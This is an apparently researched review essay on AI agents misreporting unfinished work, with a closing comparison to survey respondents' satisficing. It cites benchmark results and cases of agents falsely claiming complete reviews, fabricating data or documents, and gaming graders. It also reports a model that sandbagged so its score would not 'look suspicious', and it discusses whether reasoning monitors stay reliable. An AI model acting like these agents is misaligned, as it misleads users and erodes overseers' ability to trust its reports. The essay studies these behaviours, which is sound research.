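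At the late checkpoint, the model was usually honest if it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and its reasoning often made this choice explicit. If training had only made the model careless with the truth, its honesty would not have depended so strongly on what it believed about the grader.

Neither checkpoint had received safety training, so the rates do not describe the o3 that people used. The documents may also have influenced the model in other ways. Both sets made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. That shared effect does not easily explain why the two sets differed much more in their effects at the late checkpoint.

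OpenAI reports a related trend on its alignment site. During capabilities training, o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how a task is graded or overseen, in games as well as in evaluations. OpenAI adds that such reasoning is not harmful in itself. Neither study varied a length penalty or token budget, so neither shows that resource pressure makes a model attend more to its grader.

### Other explanations for the same report

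To game the grader in the sense Højmark and colleagues measure, an agent must consider what the grader rewards. A false report can also have simpler causes.

The agent may have learned a goal that matched real completion during training but differs from it afterwards. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward. Similarly, if nearly every successful attempt in training ended with a confident statement that the work was complete, and such statements were nearly always true, an agent could learn to make the statement without learning to check it. This could happen even with a grader that is hard to fool, if training contained too few false claims of completion for the agent to learn the difference between claiming to finish and finishing.

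The agent may also have lost track of what it did. Compaction can remove the record of which files it hasn't read, and an agent that delegates work depends on what its subagents report. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Their test files fit within every model's context window, so lost context is a weaker explanation for the overclaims they found. A model can still overlook something in its window, but if the overclaims were plain errors, agents should sometimes also report fewer files than they opened.

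Language models could learn to make false reports by imitating human writing, because people who write up a review seldom list everything they skipped. Imitation explains o3's invented past experiences better than gaming the grader does, because it is hard to see how inventing them would earn a reward. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model already made up evidence before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to imitate human arguments. Readers sometimes found that evidence nonsensical, and they found the evidence it made up after reinforcement learning more convincing. Models may therefore learn to make false claims through imitation, and a grader that cannot detect them may reinforce the most persuasive ones.

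Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds two explanations for poor work on tasks that nobody checks. An agent may never have learned to do such work well because training gave it too little feedback. Or it may not try very hard, which length penalties and poor oversight can encourage. Both explain why an agent leaves work unfinished better than they explain why it misreports that work.

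Experiments could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Gaming the grader | False reports become rarer when the agent believes that the grader inspects its trajectory |
| A goal that matched completion in training | That belief changes little, but training on unfinished tasks with checked reports helps |
| Lost context or plain error | An accurate list of unopened files removes most false reports, and mistakes run in both directions |
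| Imitation of human write-ups | False reports are already common before reinforcement learning and vary with the style of report requested |

No single result would be decisive. A list of unopened files, for example, might also suggest to the agent that somebody is checking. Højmark and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the test in the first row, and it favours the explanation that the agent is gaming the grader, though only for one model in one kind of task. More than one explanation can also be true at once, and the explanation can differ from one model to another.

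### What hiding requires

An agent can overclaim without intending to mislead anyone. The stronger claim that it hid unfinished work requires two things: when it wrote the report, the agent had the information that work was missing, and it left this out because of how the reader or grader would respond. A false sentence by itself does not establish either condition. Deceptive inflation, as Lang and colleagues define it, does not establish them either, since an agent can meet that definition without representing the evaluator.

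There is some evidence that models still have the correct answer when they give a dishonest one. In one version of the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, before reinforcement learning began. The probe could still identify the correct answer after the model's answers had become dishonest. This result does not show whether that information influenced the dishonest answers.

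Wen and colleagues had less success with a different probe. It detected flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model. Their probe tested for a general sign of bad behaviour, while Bottman and Oblomkov's tested for the answer to a particular puzzle, so its failure does not show that the model internally represented its wrong programs as correct.

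An agent's later admission that it didn't finish a task is only limited evidence that it knew this when it reported the task as finished. Greenblatt's agent conceded that it had not made the code conversion, so it could evidently access that information, but his question may have prompted it to look for the first time.

Reasoning written before the report is better evidence. According to the summary of its reasoning, o3-mini recognized that it had skipped steps and decided to say otherwise. Højmark and colleagues cite another case, from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos. The model had gained access to the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution. Its stated reason was that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Both examples were selected, so they show that models sometimes hide what they did, but not how many false reports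 this accounts for.

### Whether length penalties shorten the evidence

Much of this evidence comes from models' written reasoning, which length penalties also shorten. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports that reading a model's reasoning has been effective for detecting misbehaviour, but warns that some kinds of training may make the reasoning less revealing.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, using three small models and three ways of rewarding or forcing shorter reasoning. They first measured how much the reasoning helped another model predict the answers to similar questions. It helped less in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. In one setting, however, the reasoning became 65% shorter and slightly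 more useful for prediction, so shortening alone does not necessarily make reasoning less useful.

They also gave the models misleading cues, such as a user's political views or a false statement that most doctors favoured a certain diagnosis. A monitor then read the reasoning to detect whether the cue had changed the answer. The monitor mostly worked as well as before, except where training had shortened the reasoning very heavily. The researchers point out that a model needs only a sentence to acknowledge a cue's influence, while a full explanation of a medical decision may take thousands of tokens.

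A model also needs only a sentence to note that some files remain unread, so moderate pressure to shorten its reasoning may not remove that note. But these models answered single questions, so they had no long task to cut short. A model can also leave the grader out of its reasoning, however long that reasoning is. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned.

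## How often agents misreport completion, and whether pressure raises the rate

OverclaimBench, the set of file reviews that includes the payments repository, provides the most direct measurement of how often agents misreport their work. Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models on it, for 1,140 runs in all. The agent left some files unopened in 67.9% of the runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report.

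### Five reviews that fit in the context window

Each task asks an agent to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. The researchers planted defects in every collection:

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Tokens | Share of smallest proprietary window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 | 17,381 | 3.5% |
| Review the configuration of a computer infrastructure | 100 | 1 | 53,616 | 10.7% |
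| Decide whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4 | 99,792 | 20.0% |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | 380,878 | 76.2% |
| Plan a software team's next round of work | 519 | 3 | 133,374 | 26.7% |

Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' harnesses, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times at high effort, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews.

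The instructions set no token budget, and the agents ended every run themselves. All five collections fitted in the context window of every proprietary model, though the researchers could not rule out some effect of context limits on the open-weight models. Agents therefore misreport their work even without an imposed shortage. Pressure during training could still have contributed, and so could the request for a single page.

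The rule for counting a file as touched is lenient. The agent's tools only have to return one line that appears in no other file of the collection. A search that returns such a line is enough, but seeing the file's name is not. An agent could read one such line of every file, claim a complete review, and still escape the overclaim label. In practice, only 19.3% of runs read every line, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines.

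Software computed the coverage from the trajectory. For incomplete runs, a language model compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out or claimed a full review. When the researchers repeated this judgment eight times for each run, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of runs. Most disagreements were about whether a misleading report made a false claim or only omitted the gap, so they hardly affect the total for misleading reports.

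### False claims and silence

Of the 774 incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit false claim of a complete review and 27.5% with silence about the gap. Agents admitted it in the remaining 19.6%. The models differed both in how often they misled the user and in how they did it:

| Model | Runs with untouched files | False claim, share of those | Silence, share of those | Misleading in total |
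|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
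| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

A test that counted only explicit false claims would make Grok-4.6 look by far the most honest of these models, because it rarely claimed to have read everything. But it usually didn't disclose that it had left some of the material unread.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of a collection claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. In the most extreme published run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full, which is hard to explain as a counting error.

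The rates apply to demanding reviews, not to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against Anthropic's models.

### Missed defects

Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 42.0% for runs that stayed silent and 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines that reveal it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not, so the misses came mostly from unread text and not from the false claim itself. The claim still matters because it removes the user's reason to check the work again.

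Agents that admitted their gaps missed the largest share of defects, 76.8%. But the percentages pool all five tasks, and many of the admissions came from the proof review, where defects were hardest to find. The higher miss rate therefore does not show that honest agents review less carefully.

### What happened when agents had to delegate

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether sharing the work among subagents makes reports more accurate. They ran the same tasks on three Claude and three GPT models in another 1,200 runs. The models had to use subagents for substantial parts of the review in half of the runs and could not use them in the other half.

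| Result | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation clearly improved the reviews. It also reduced the number of misleading reports, from about 276 to 183, because fewer runs were incomplete. But the share of incomplete runs with misleading reports rose, so the lower count doesn't show that the agents became more honest.

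The share may have risen partly because different runs were incomplete. Agents with subagents usually missed only a few files and may not have noticed. The main agent also has to rely on its subagents' reports. Most of the rise came from the Claude models, since the GPT models misled the user in nearly all incomplete runs, with or without subagents. Within each family, the more capable models were no more likely to disclose a gap.

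In the experiment, when subagents took over much of the main agent's reading, agents finished more of the work but were no more open about what they left undone. This evidence about pressure is only suggestive, because the researchers changed who did the reading, not how many tokens or how much time the agents had.

### Failures that agents report as successes

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compares agents' claims with the state of the software they were supposed to change. An airline agent might tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the database contains none. Advani calls this false success. This category is broader than overclaiming because it includes agents that made a mistake without noticing.

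On tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers, agents from eight model families failed in 1,730 of 9,876 trajectories. They claimed success in 35.6% of these failures and acknowledged the problem in 43.5%, and their closing message was ambiguous in the rest. The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often argued that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

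False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecommunications tasks. Telecommunications is the only one of the three domains where the simulated customer can also check the result, which may discourage false claims. However, it differs from the other two in other ways, so the lower share may have a different cause.

In the second set of data, from AppWorld, agents reported success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs, or 75.8%, the study's highest overall rate. AppWorld's agents use email, payment, music and shopping apps, and finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Automatic tests then check what changed in the apps.

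The 75.8% is a share of the failed runs in which the agent wrote a status, not of all runs. Advani left out runs that stopped without one, and counting them as failures would lower the share. He also left out two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success" when they finished. The models, which include GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are old by 2026 standards. The figure is evidence that agents also falsely report success when they report through a single database field, but it is a poor estimate of how often today's agents do so.

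Advani then asked five language models to judge which customer-service runs had succeeded. On his measure, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation of true from false successes. No judge scored above 0.65 under any of the instructions he tried, even with the full task specification. All five tended to rate an honestly reported failure as less complete than a false success, though both had failed. Agents trained with such a judge would be rewarded more for false claims than for admitting failure, as the earlier account of incentives assumed.

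### Easy tasks and hard tasks

On AppWorld, agents falsely reported success in a larger share of their failures on easy tasks than on hard ones. The share was 88.2% at the lowest difficulty level, 76.0% at the middle level and 70.1% at the highest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely reported success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. On hard tasks, the agents that falsely reported success made more calls, averaging 51 compared with 34.

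METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, seems to have found the opposite. According to Smyth and colleagues, its *Frontier risk report* of May 2026 describes more cheating on METR's hardest tasks, as well as agents fabricating accomplishments or presenting them misleadingly.

Both findings can be true because Advani measures the share of failures that agents report as successes, while METR's finding concerns how often agents cheat on a task at all. If agents failed 10 of 100 easy tasks and 60 of 100 hard ones, Advani's percentages would give about 9 false successes on the easy tasks and 42 on the hard ones, even though agents are less likely to report a given failure as a success when the task is hard. Cheating also covers more than false reports, and METR tested much newer models.

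Neither finding is much evidence about the effect of pressure. On AppWorld, the share of failures reported as successes fell as tasks got harder, though it should have risen if difficulty worked like pressure and made agents less honest. But difficulty also affects whether an agent notices that it failed. Failures on hard tasks tend to produce errors that the agent can hardly overlook, while a failure on an easy task may be a small mistake that it never noticed. The higher share on easy tasks could therefore come from more unnoticed errors, with no difference in honesty.

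### Tasks that cannot be done as asked

Researchers can remove some of this uncertainty by making the obstacle impossible to miss. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 200 tasks that the agents could not complete as instructed, so an honest agent needed only to report the problem. In some tasks, the file-reading tool returned an error. In others, the file lacked the answer, or the agent had to download a document that did not exist.

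Averaged over the models, agents failed to report the obstacle in 54% to 76% of runs, depending on its type. When the document did not exist, they invented one and passed it off as the download in about 45% of runs. The researchers counted an agent as honest if either its answer or the invented file contained any hint that the content was not real.

These agents had no way to finish, so the experiment measures misreporting separately from premature stopping. They misreported at high rates even without a budget, a deadline or any encouragement to deceive.

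Ordinary features of the request did matter. Guo and colleagues took three of the models and removed either a required answer format, such as a choice from a list, or the second task that normally followed the download. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did not report the problem:

| Model | Fixed answer format | Free answer | Download and second task | Download only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
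| DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus | 87.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Kimi-k2 | 95.0% | 72.5% | 90.0% | 76.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 87.5% | 52.5% | 62.5% | 60.0% |

An agent that must answer by choosing one of four options has no obvious place to mention a broken tool. A strict word limit on the final report could have a similar effect, though Guo and colleagues did not test one. The answer format explains only part of the behaviour, because agents concealed the problem in about half or more of the runs even when they could answer freely.

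### Searches and long cases

Agents that search large collections seldom know whether they have found everything. Ko and colleagues called this problem "illusory completion" in a 2026 paper on search agents. Smyth and colleagues cite that paper as an example of checking individual claims against evidence.

*MExAS* (2026), a test of exhaustive search, includes an audit of 300 final messages from newer models. The auditors looked for any acknowledgement that the search might be incomplete, such as a mention of unchecked documents. Of the 200 messages from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-6.1-Sol or GPT-6-Astra, 184 contained no such acknowledgement. In one of the other 16, the agent said it had individually reviewed only 6,150 of 145,478 records. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged possible gaps in 72 of its 100 runs and mentioned some limitation of its method in another 27. The audit did not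 record which answers the agents had missed, so some of the 184 messages may have had nothing to disclose.

*BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long cases in which they act on behalf of patients, with a limit of 150 actions. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished and 219 because it reached the limit. None of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 87 incomplete runs reached the limit. The researchers attribute most of the unfinished cases to agents failing to find a way to solve them, so many of these agents may have stopped because they were stuck.

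Two reviewers then read the closing summaries without knowing the results. Of 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome. This percentage measures how often a claim of completion is wrong. It is not comparable with the 80.4% from OverclaimBench, which is a share of incomplete runs.

### Reports in everyday coding

Researchers choose the tasks in benchmarks, sometimes because those tasks provoke misreporting. Records of ordinary work avoid this problem but usually reveal only the false reports that somebody noticed. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects and looked for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. Smyth and colleagues report that inaccurate reporting of the agent's own work made up 22.58% of these episodes.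 The share of sessions in which agents misreported their work may be different, because many sessions contained no objection and many false reports may have drawn none.

Developers objected less often over time, but a growing share of their objections were about inaccurate reporting. This does not show that agents misreport more often, since the share may have grown only because developers had fewer other complaints.

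In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of coding sessions and checked one report from each against the records of the work, rather than relying on objections. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. This is probably the best estimate for everyday use, but it also includes errors unrelated to unfinished work, such as a wrong technical explanation from an agent that completed its task.

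The researchers separately analysed 339 claims that agents took back after users challenged them. Overstated success was the most common kind, at 69.3%. In one session, an agent changed how a program sets up its database and announced, without evidence, that the missing tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it was meant to run. On average, dealing with such a claim took 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of agent time.

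Model developers have begun to track the problem themselves. Anthropic publishes a safety document, called a system card, with each release, and its cards for the Claude 5 models score "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

### Experiments that add pressure

Misreporting rates are high even without an imposed shortage, but a shortage could still raise them. No experiment found so far changes only a token budget, a length limit or a deadline and then checks whether the agents' final reports are honest. Nabi and colleagues come closest, but they measured whether the repaired programs worked, not what the agents said about them.

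According to Smyth and colleagues, SPADE-Bench (Bu and colleagues, 2026) puts agents under a different kind of pressure and compares the plan they announce with the tools they then use. An agent that breaks its plan can still give an honest final report if it explains that it changed course.

In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave agents 33 research tasks, each with a flaw that made honest completion impossible, and varied how strongly the instructions insisted on a finished result. In one task, Claude 4.6 Sonnet received a table of sensor readings with column headings but no data. It reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, described the condition of machines that did not exist and recommended a maintenance schedule.

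When the researchers removed the wording that pressed for completion, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. Agents invented data as often as before, but now usually disclosed it. This is the clearest evidence that some form of pressure can change reporting on its own. However, agents may react differently to a limit on tokens or time than to an instruction to deliver a result.

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 1,532 pairs of tasks in 28 professional settings. In each pair, one version is neutral and the other adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict between goals. On average over nine models and three kinds of task, these additions raised the rate of deception by 41.64 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Sol's rate, for instance, rose from 2.2% to 36.8% on tasks that involve using tools and reporting the results. Tools that fail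 in these tasks fail in the same way in both versions, so having less to report does not explain the increase.

*DecepEval* cannot isolate resource pressure. Both versions of each task have the same budget, and its pressure category combines time limits with penalties, high stakes and demanding users. In one task, an editor warns that missing the deadline will count as a failure and may lead to the agent's replacement. In another, the instructions say that accurately reporting unmodified code may bring a penalty. An agent that lies in the second task may be responding to the penalty for honesty rather than the shortage of time. Some added instructions come close to requesting a false report, such as one to mark an unresolved security case as completed.

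In the tool-using tasks, pressure raised deception in all nine models, but in seven of them it had the smallest effect of the four conditions. Incentives had the largest effect in eight models. Time limits are only one part of the pressure condition, so any effect they have on their own could be even smaller.

The neutral versions also show that a model's honesty in one test is a poor guide to its honesty in another. In long tasks without added pressure, Xu and colleagues found deception in 58.3% of Claude Opus 5's runs and 1.5% of GPT-5.6-Sol's. Among incomplete runs in OverclaimBench, however, Opus 5 was the least misleading model and GPT-5.6-Sol was one of the most misleading. The tests define their rates differently, but that alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. Findings about budgets may likewise not generalize from one kind of task to another.

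More pressure does not always increase deception. When Xu and colleagues gave Opus 5 an incentive and then added pressure, conflict and opportunity one after another, deception fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, while outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The model often warned about the safety of the request, which suggests that the combined inducements had become obvious. A token budget is an ordinary part of a request, so it would probably not provoke such a refusal.

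## When survey respondents cut corners, and what predicts it

Survey respondents often give questions less thought than the questions require, and the completed form rarely shows which answers they considered carefully. Researchers have studied this problem for decades. They can experiment on it more easily than outsiders can experiment on an agent's training, because they can lengthen a questionnaire or move a question from the beginning to the end, then compare the answers.

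### Four steps and two kinds of shortcut

Answering a question well takes four steps, which *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) sets out for questions about attitudes. Suppose a survey asks how satisfied someone is with the local hospital. The respondent has to understand the question, which includes deciding whether it covers the emergency department. They then recall their visits, weigh the good ones against the bad, and choose a point on the scale.

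Jon Krosnick argued in 1991 that many respondents satisfice instead of completing these steps fully. In weak satisficing, they take every step but with less care. The hospital patient might recall only the latest visit and, as Krosnick (2009) describes, offer the first answer that seems acceptable. In strong satisficing, they skip recall and judgement altogether. Holbrook, Green and Krosnick (2003), in *Telephone Versus Face-to-Face Interviewing of National Probability Samples with Long Questionnaires*, describe such respondents as looking for an answer that will seem reasonable to the interviewer and be easy to defend. Fu's coding agent similarly aimed for whatever it guessed the grader would accept.

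Survey respondents rarely have to report how carefully they answered, so research on satisficing is mainly evidence of people doing less work. Some respondents also give false answers to avoid follow-up questions, which is closer to misreported completion.

### Signs of satisficing

Researchers can't observe recall or judgement directly, so they count patterns in the answers. One is straightlining, which means giving identical or nearly identical answers to a set of questions that share a response scale (Kim, Dykema and colleagues, *Straightlining*, 2019). These questions usually appear in a grid, so a respondent can go down one column without reading the rows. Other signs are answering very fast and choosing "don't know" instead of forming an opinion. Krosnick (1991) also lists agreeing with whatever a question asserts, preferring to keep things as they are, and choosing at random.

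Researchers can tell that respondents are taking the first acceptable option only if the order of the options varies. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) used an experiment in the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Respondents chose the most desirable qualities in a child from a list, and different groups saw the list in different orders. Respondents chose a quality more often when it was near the top, especially if they were less cognitively sophisticated. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, respondents often favor the last ones instead, probably because those are easiest to remember.

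### Krosnick's formula

According to Krosnick, satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation increase. Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, a systematic review of this research, print his formula as follows:

p (Satisficing) = a₁ (Task difficulty) / [a₂ (Ability) × a₃ (Motivation)]

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are weights for the three factors. The formula works better as a claim about how the factors combine than as a way to calculate a rate, because the factors have no units and the ratio can exceed 1, even though p suggests a probability.

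The important part of that claim is the multiplication. Set all the weights and the difficulty to 1, and take two respondents with a motivation of 4 and abilities of 2 and 1:

| Ability | Result with motivation 4 | Result with motivation 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Halving motivation doubles the result for both respondents, but the absolute increase is larger for the less able one. If the factors were added instead of multiplied, the same loss of motivation would raise both results by the same amount. Krosnick considered addition possible but multiplication more likely.

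The formula also treats difficulty and motivation as separate, although a hard question may discourage the person answering it. *Presidential Address. Far From Ordinary Questions* (2020) points out that survey researchers have paid little attention to this effect. If the effect is strong, difficulty increases satisficing both directly and by lowering motivation, and studies that vary only difficulty may attribute to difficulty some of the effect of lost motivation.

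### Long questionnaires and late questions

Herzog and Bachman (1981) compared a long questionnaire with five shorter ones. Seniors at nine American high schools, 1,050 in all, answered the long one in 1978, and large national samples of seniors answered the shorter ones. When a large set of questions came late in the long questionnaire, students were more likely to give the same answer to most or all of them. This changed the average answers and the correlations between questions in the same set, but had much less effect on correlations between questions in different sets. The students at the nine schools may have differed from the national samples in other ways, so length may not explain the whole difference.

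Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, varied the length of a web survey, telling people it would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and moved questions to different places in it. The longer the announced time, the fewer people started and finished. Answers to later questions were faster, shorter and more uniform. If the questions had stayed in the same order, this might have been because the later ones were duller or harder. Revilla and Hoehne (2020) add that respondents in this experiment also skipped more of the questions near the end.

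A questionnaire's announced length and its actual length can have separate effects. Sandelin (2022), in *Effects of questionnaire length*, cites several web studies that found no relationship between length and participation when the invitation did not mention length. People can't decline a survey because of a length they don't know about, but they can still get tired once they start.

Shortening a questionnaire does not always improve the answers. *Surely Shorter is Better?* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in Austria in which people completed either a 50-minute or a 35-minute version (approximate lengths) of the European Social Survey by themselves. The shorter version had a slightly higher response rate, but the two otherwise differed little. Perhaps 35 minutes is already long enough to tire people, or people willing to start a survey this long are also willing to answer it carefully.

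### Telephone and face-to-face interviews

Holbrook and colleagues expected more satisficing on the telephone than in person, for three reasons. Telephone respondents can't see the interviewer's interest in their answers, both people hurry because silence feels awkward on a call, and respondents can cook or watch television without the interviewer noticing.

To test this, Holbrook and colleagues analysed three American surveys that asked the same questions in both ways. The researchers adjusted the results for differences in education, income, age and other characteristics:

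| Year | Sign of satisficing | Face to face | Telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | "No opinion" on one question | 62% | 69% |
| 1976 | Similar ratings (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 1976 | Agreed or answered "yes" | 33% | 37% |
| 1982 | "No opinion" where offered | 17% | 24% |
| 1982 | Similar ratings (0 to 1) | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 2000 | "No opinion" where offered | 11% | 19% |
| 2000 | Agreed or answered "yes" | 31% | 33% |

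All seven differences were statistically significant and in the expected direction, though most were small. The high "no opinion" figures in 1976 come from a question that began by inviting people without an opinion to say so.

How burdensome an interview feels depends on more than its length. In 2000, telephone interviews were shorter on average than face-to-face ones (65 minutes versus 71), but 9% of telephone respondents complained that the interview was too long, compared with 1% of those interviewed in person.

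The surveys also give a rough test of the multiplication in Krosnick's formula, using education as a proxy for ability. Holbrook and colleagues separated respondents who had not finished high school from the rest, following a 1996 study by Narayan and Krosnick that they say linked demographic characteristics to satisficing. In 1982, the share of "no opinion" answers was 46% by telephone and 32% in person among the less educated, compared with 18% and 14% among the others. Most of the individual comparisons between education groups were too imprecise to be conclusive, but a combined analysis of all three surveys found that the telephone had a reliably larger effect on less educated respondents (z = 3.11).

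In 2000, the less educated group gave "no opinion" answers 22% of the time by telephone and 14% in person, while the more educated group did so 12% of the time by telephone and 6% in person. The increase from in-person to telephone interviews was larger in percentage points among the less educated, but proportionally larger among the more educated. These results support an interaction but not the exact formula, which implies the same proportional increase in both groups.

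These results don't isolate the effect of interviewing by telephone, because each survey recruited its telephone and face-to-face respondents separately and by different methods. In 1982, 62% of the people selected for the telephone survey took part, compared with 72% for the face-to-face survey. Statistical adjustment may not have removed every difference between the two groups.

Chang and Krosnick (2009), in *National Surveys via RDD Telephone Interviewing Versus the Internet*, gave the same questionnaire by telephone and over the internet and found more satisficing by telephone. Pace explains both comparisons better than the lack of a visible interviewer does, since people can take their time online as well as face to face. The lack of a visible interviewer can't be the full explanation for worse telephone answers, because internet respondents have no interviewer. Holbrook and colleagues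 also cite an earlier finding that when telephone respondents would have preferred another method, the most common reason was wanting more time to think.

Telephone respondents also gave more flattering answers about themselves. In the 1982 survey, they gave the socially desirable answer to 46% of the relevant questions, compared with 41% in person, and the other two surveys had similar differences. Holbrook and colleagues attribute this to weaker trust, not to lack of effort, and interviewers in the 2000 survey rated telephone respondents as more suspicious. Corner-cutting and misreporting can therefore increase under the same conditions for different reasons, and the same could be true of agents under a tight budget.

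### Which predictors hold up

Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 articles published between 1987 and 2015 that compared answer quality across conditions or groups of respondents. Of the 78 that examined task difficulty, 58 (74%) reported a significant effect, as did 39 of the 57 (68%) that examined motivation and 39 of the 64 (61%) that examined ability. These counts include effects of any size and in either direction. Journals may also be less willing to publish studies that find no effect.

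The evidence that the factors multiply each other's effects is weaker. Of the 64 articles that examined more than one factor, half reported a significant interaction, and some of the others may have tested for one without reporting it.

Support for the theory also depends on the sign that researchers count:

| Sign | Articles | Reported an effect the theory predicts | Reported an effect in the opposite direction |
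|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option because of its position | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| "Don't know" or no opinion | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Skipping questions | 34 | 18 | 12 |
| Speed of the interview | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Straightlining | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Agreeing with assertions | 24 | 8 | 6 |

The evidence mostly supports the theory for option order and "don't know" answers. For straightlining, which Herzog and Bachman found in long questionnaires, contrary results are almost as common as supporting ones. Roberts and colleagues suggest that some people agree with assertions because of their personality or culture, which would explain the mixed results for agreement.

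Interest in the topic is a surprisingly weak predictor of satisficing. In another 1987 work, *Satisficing: A Strategy for Dealing with the Demands of Survey Questions*, Krosnick and Alwin found more satisficing among less cognitively sophisticated people, but not among people who considered the topic unimportant. *Does exposure to political content drive survey satisficing?* (Anson, 2024) reports an experiment in which three emotionally charged political questions raised satisficing by about one percentage point compared with questions on other topics. That increase is small compared with the differences between telephone and face-to-face interviews in "no opinion" answers.

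A survey can still be useful when satisficing is frequent. In *Assessing survey satisficing*, Vriesema and Gehlbach (2019) found that satisficing was common in a survey of 409,721 American schoolchildren but affected data quality less than they had expected. Krosnick and Alwin, by contrast, warned that it could dramatically distort conclusions from correlations. Herzog and Bachman's results suggest that the damage depends partly on the analysis, because straightlining distorted correlations within a set of questions much more than correlations between sets.

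### What the signs may measure instead

In Holbrook and colleagues' surveys, these signs don't seem to rise and fall together, although they usually should if they all came from one tendency to save effort. More educated respondents chose "no opinion" much less often in all three surveys, but education made almost no difference to straightlining in 1976 or 1982. In 2000, more educated respondents were slightly more likely to agree with assertions, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Evidence on even a single sign can be hard to combine. Kim, Dykema and colleagues note, for example, that researchers have no standard way to measure straightlining.

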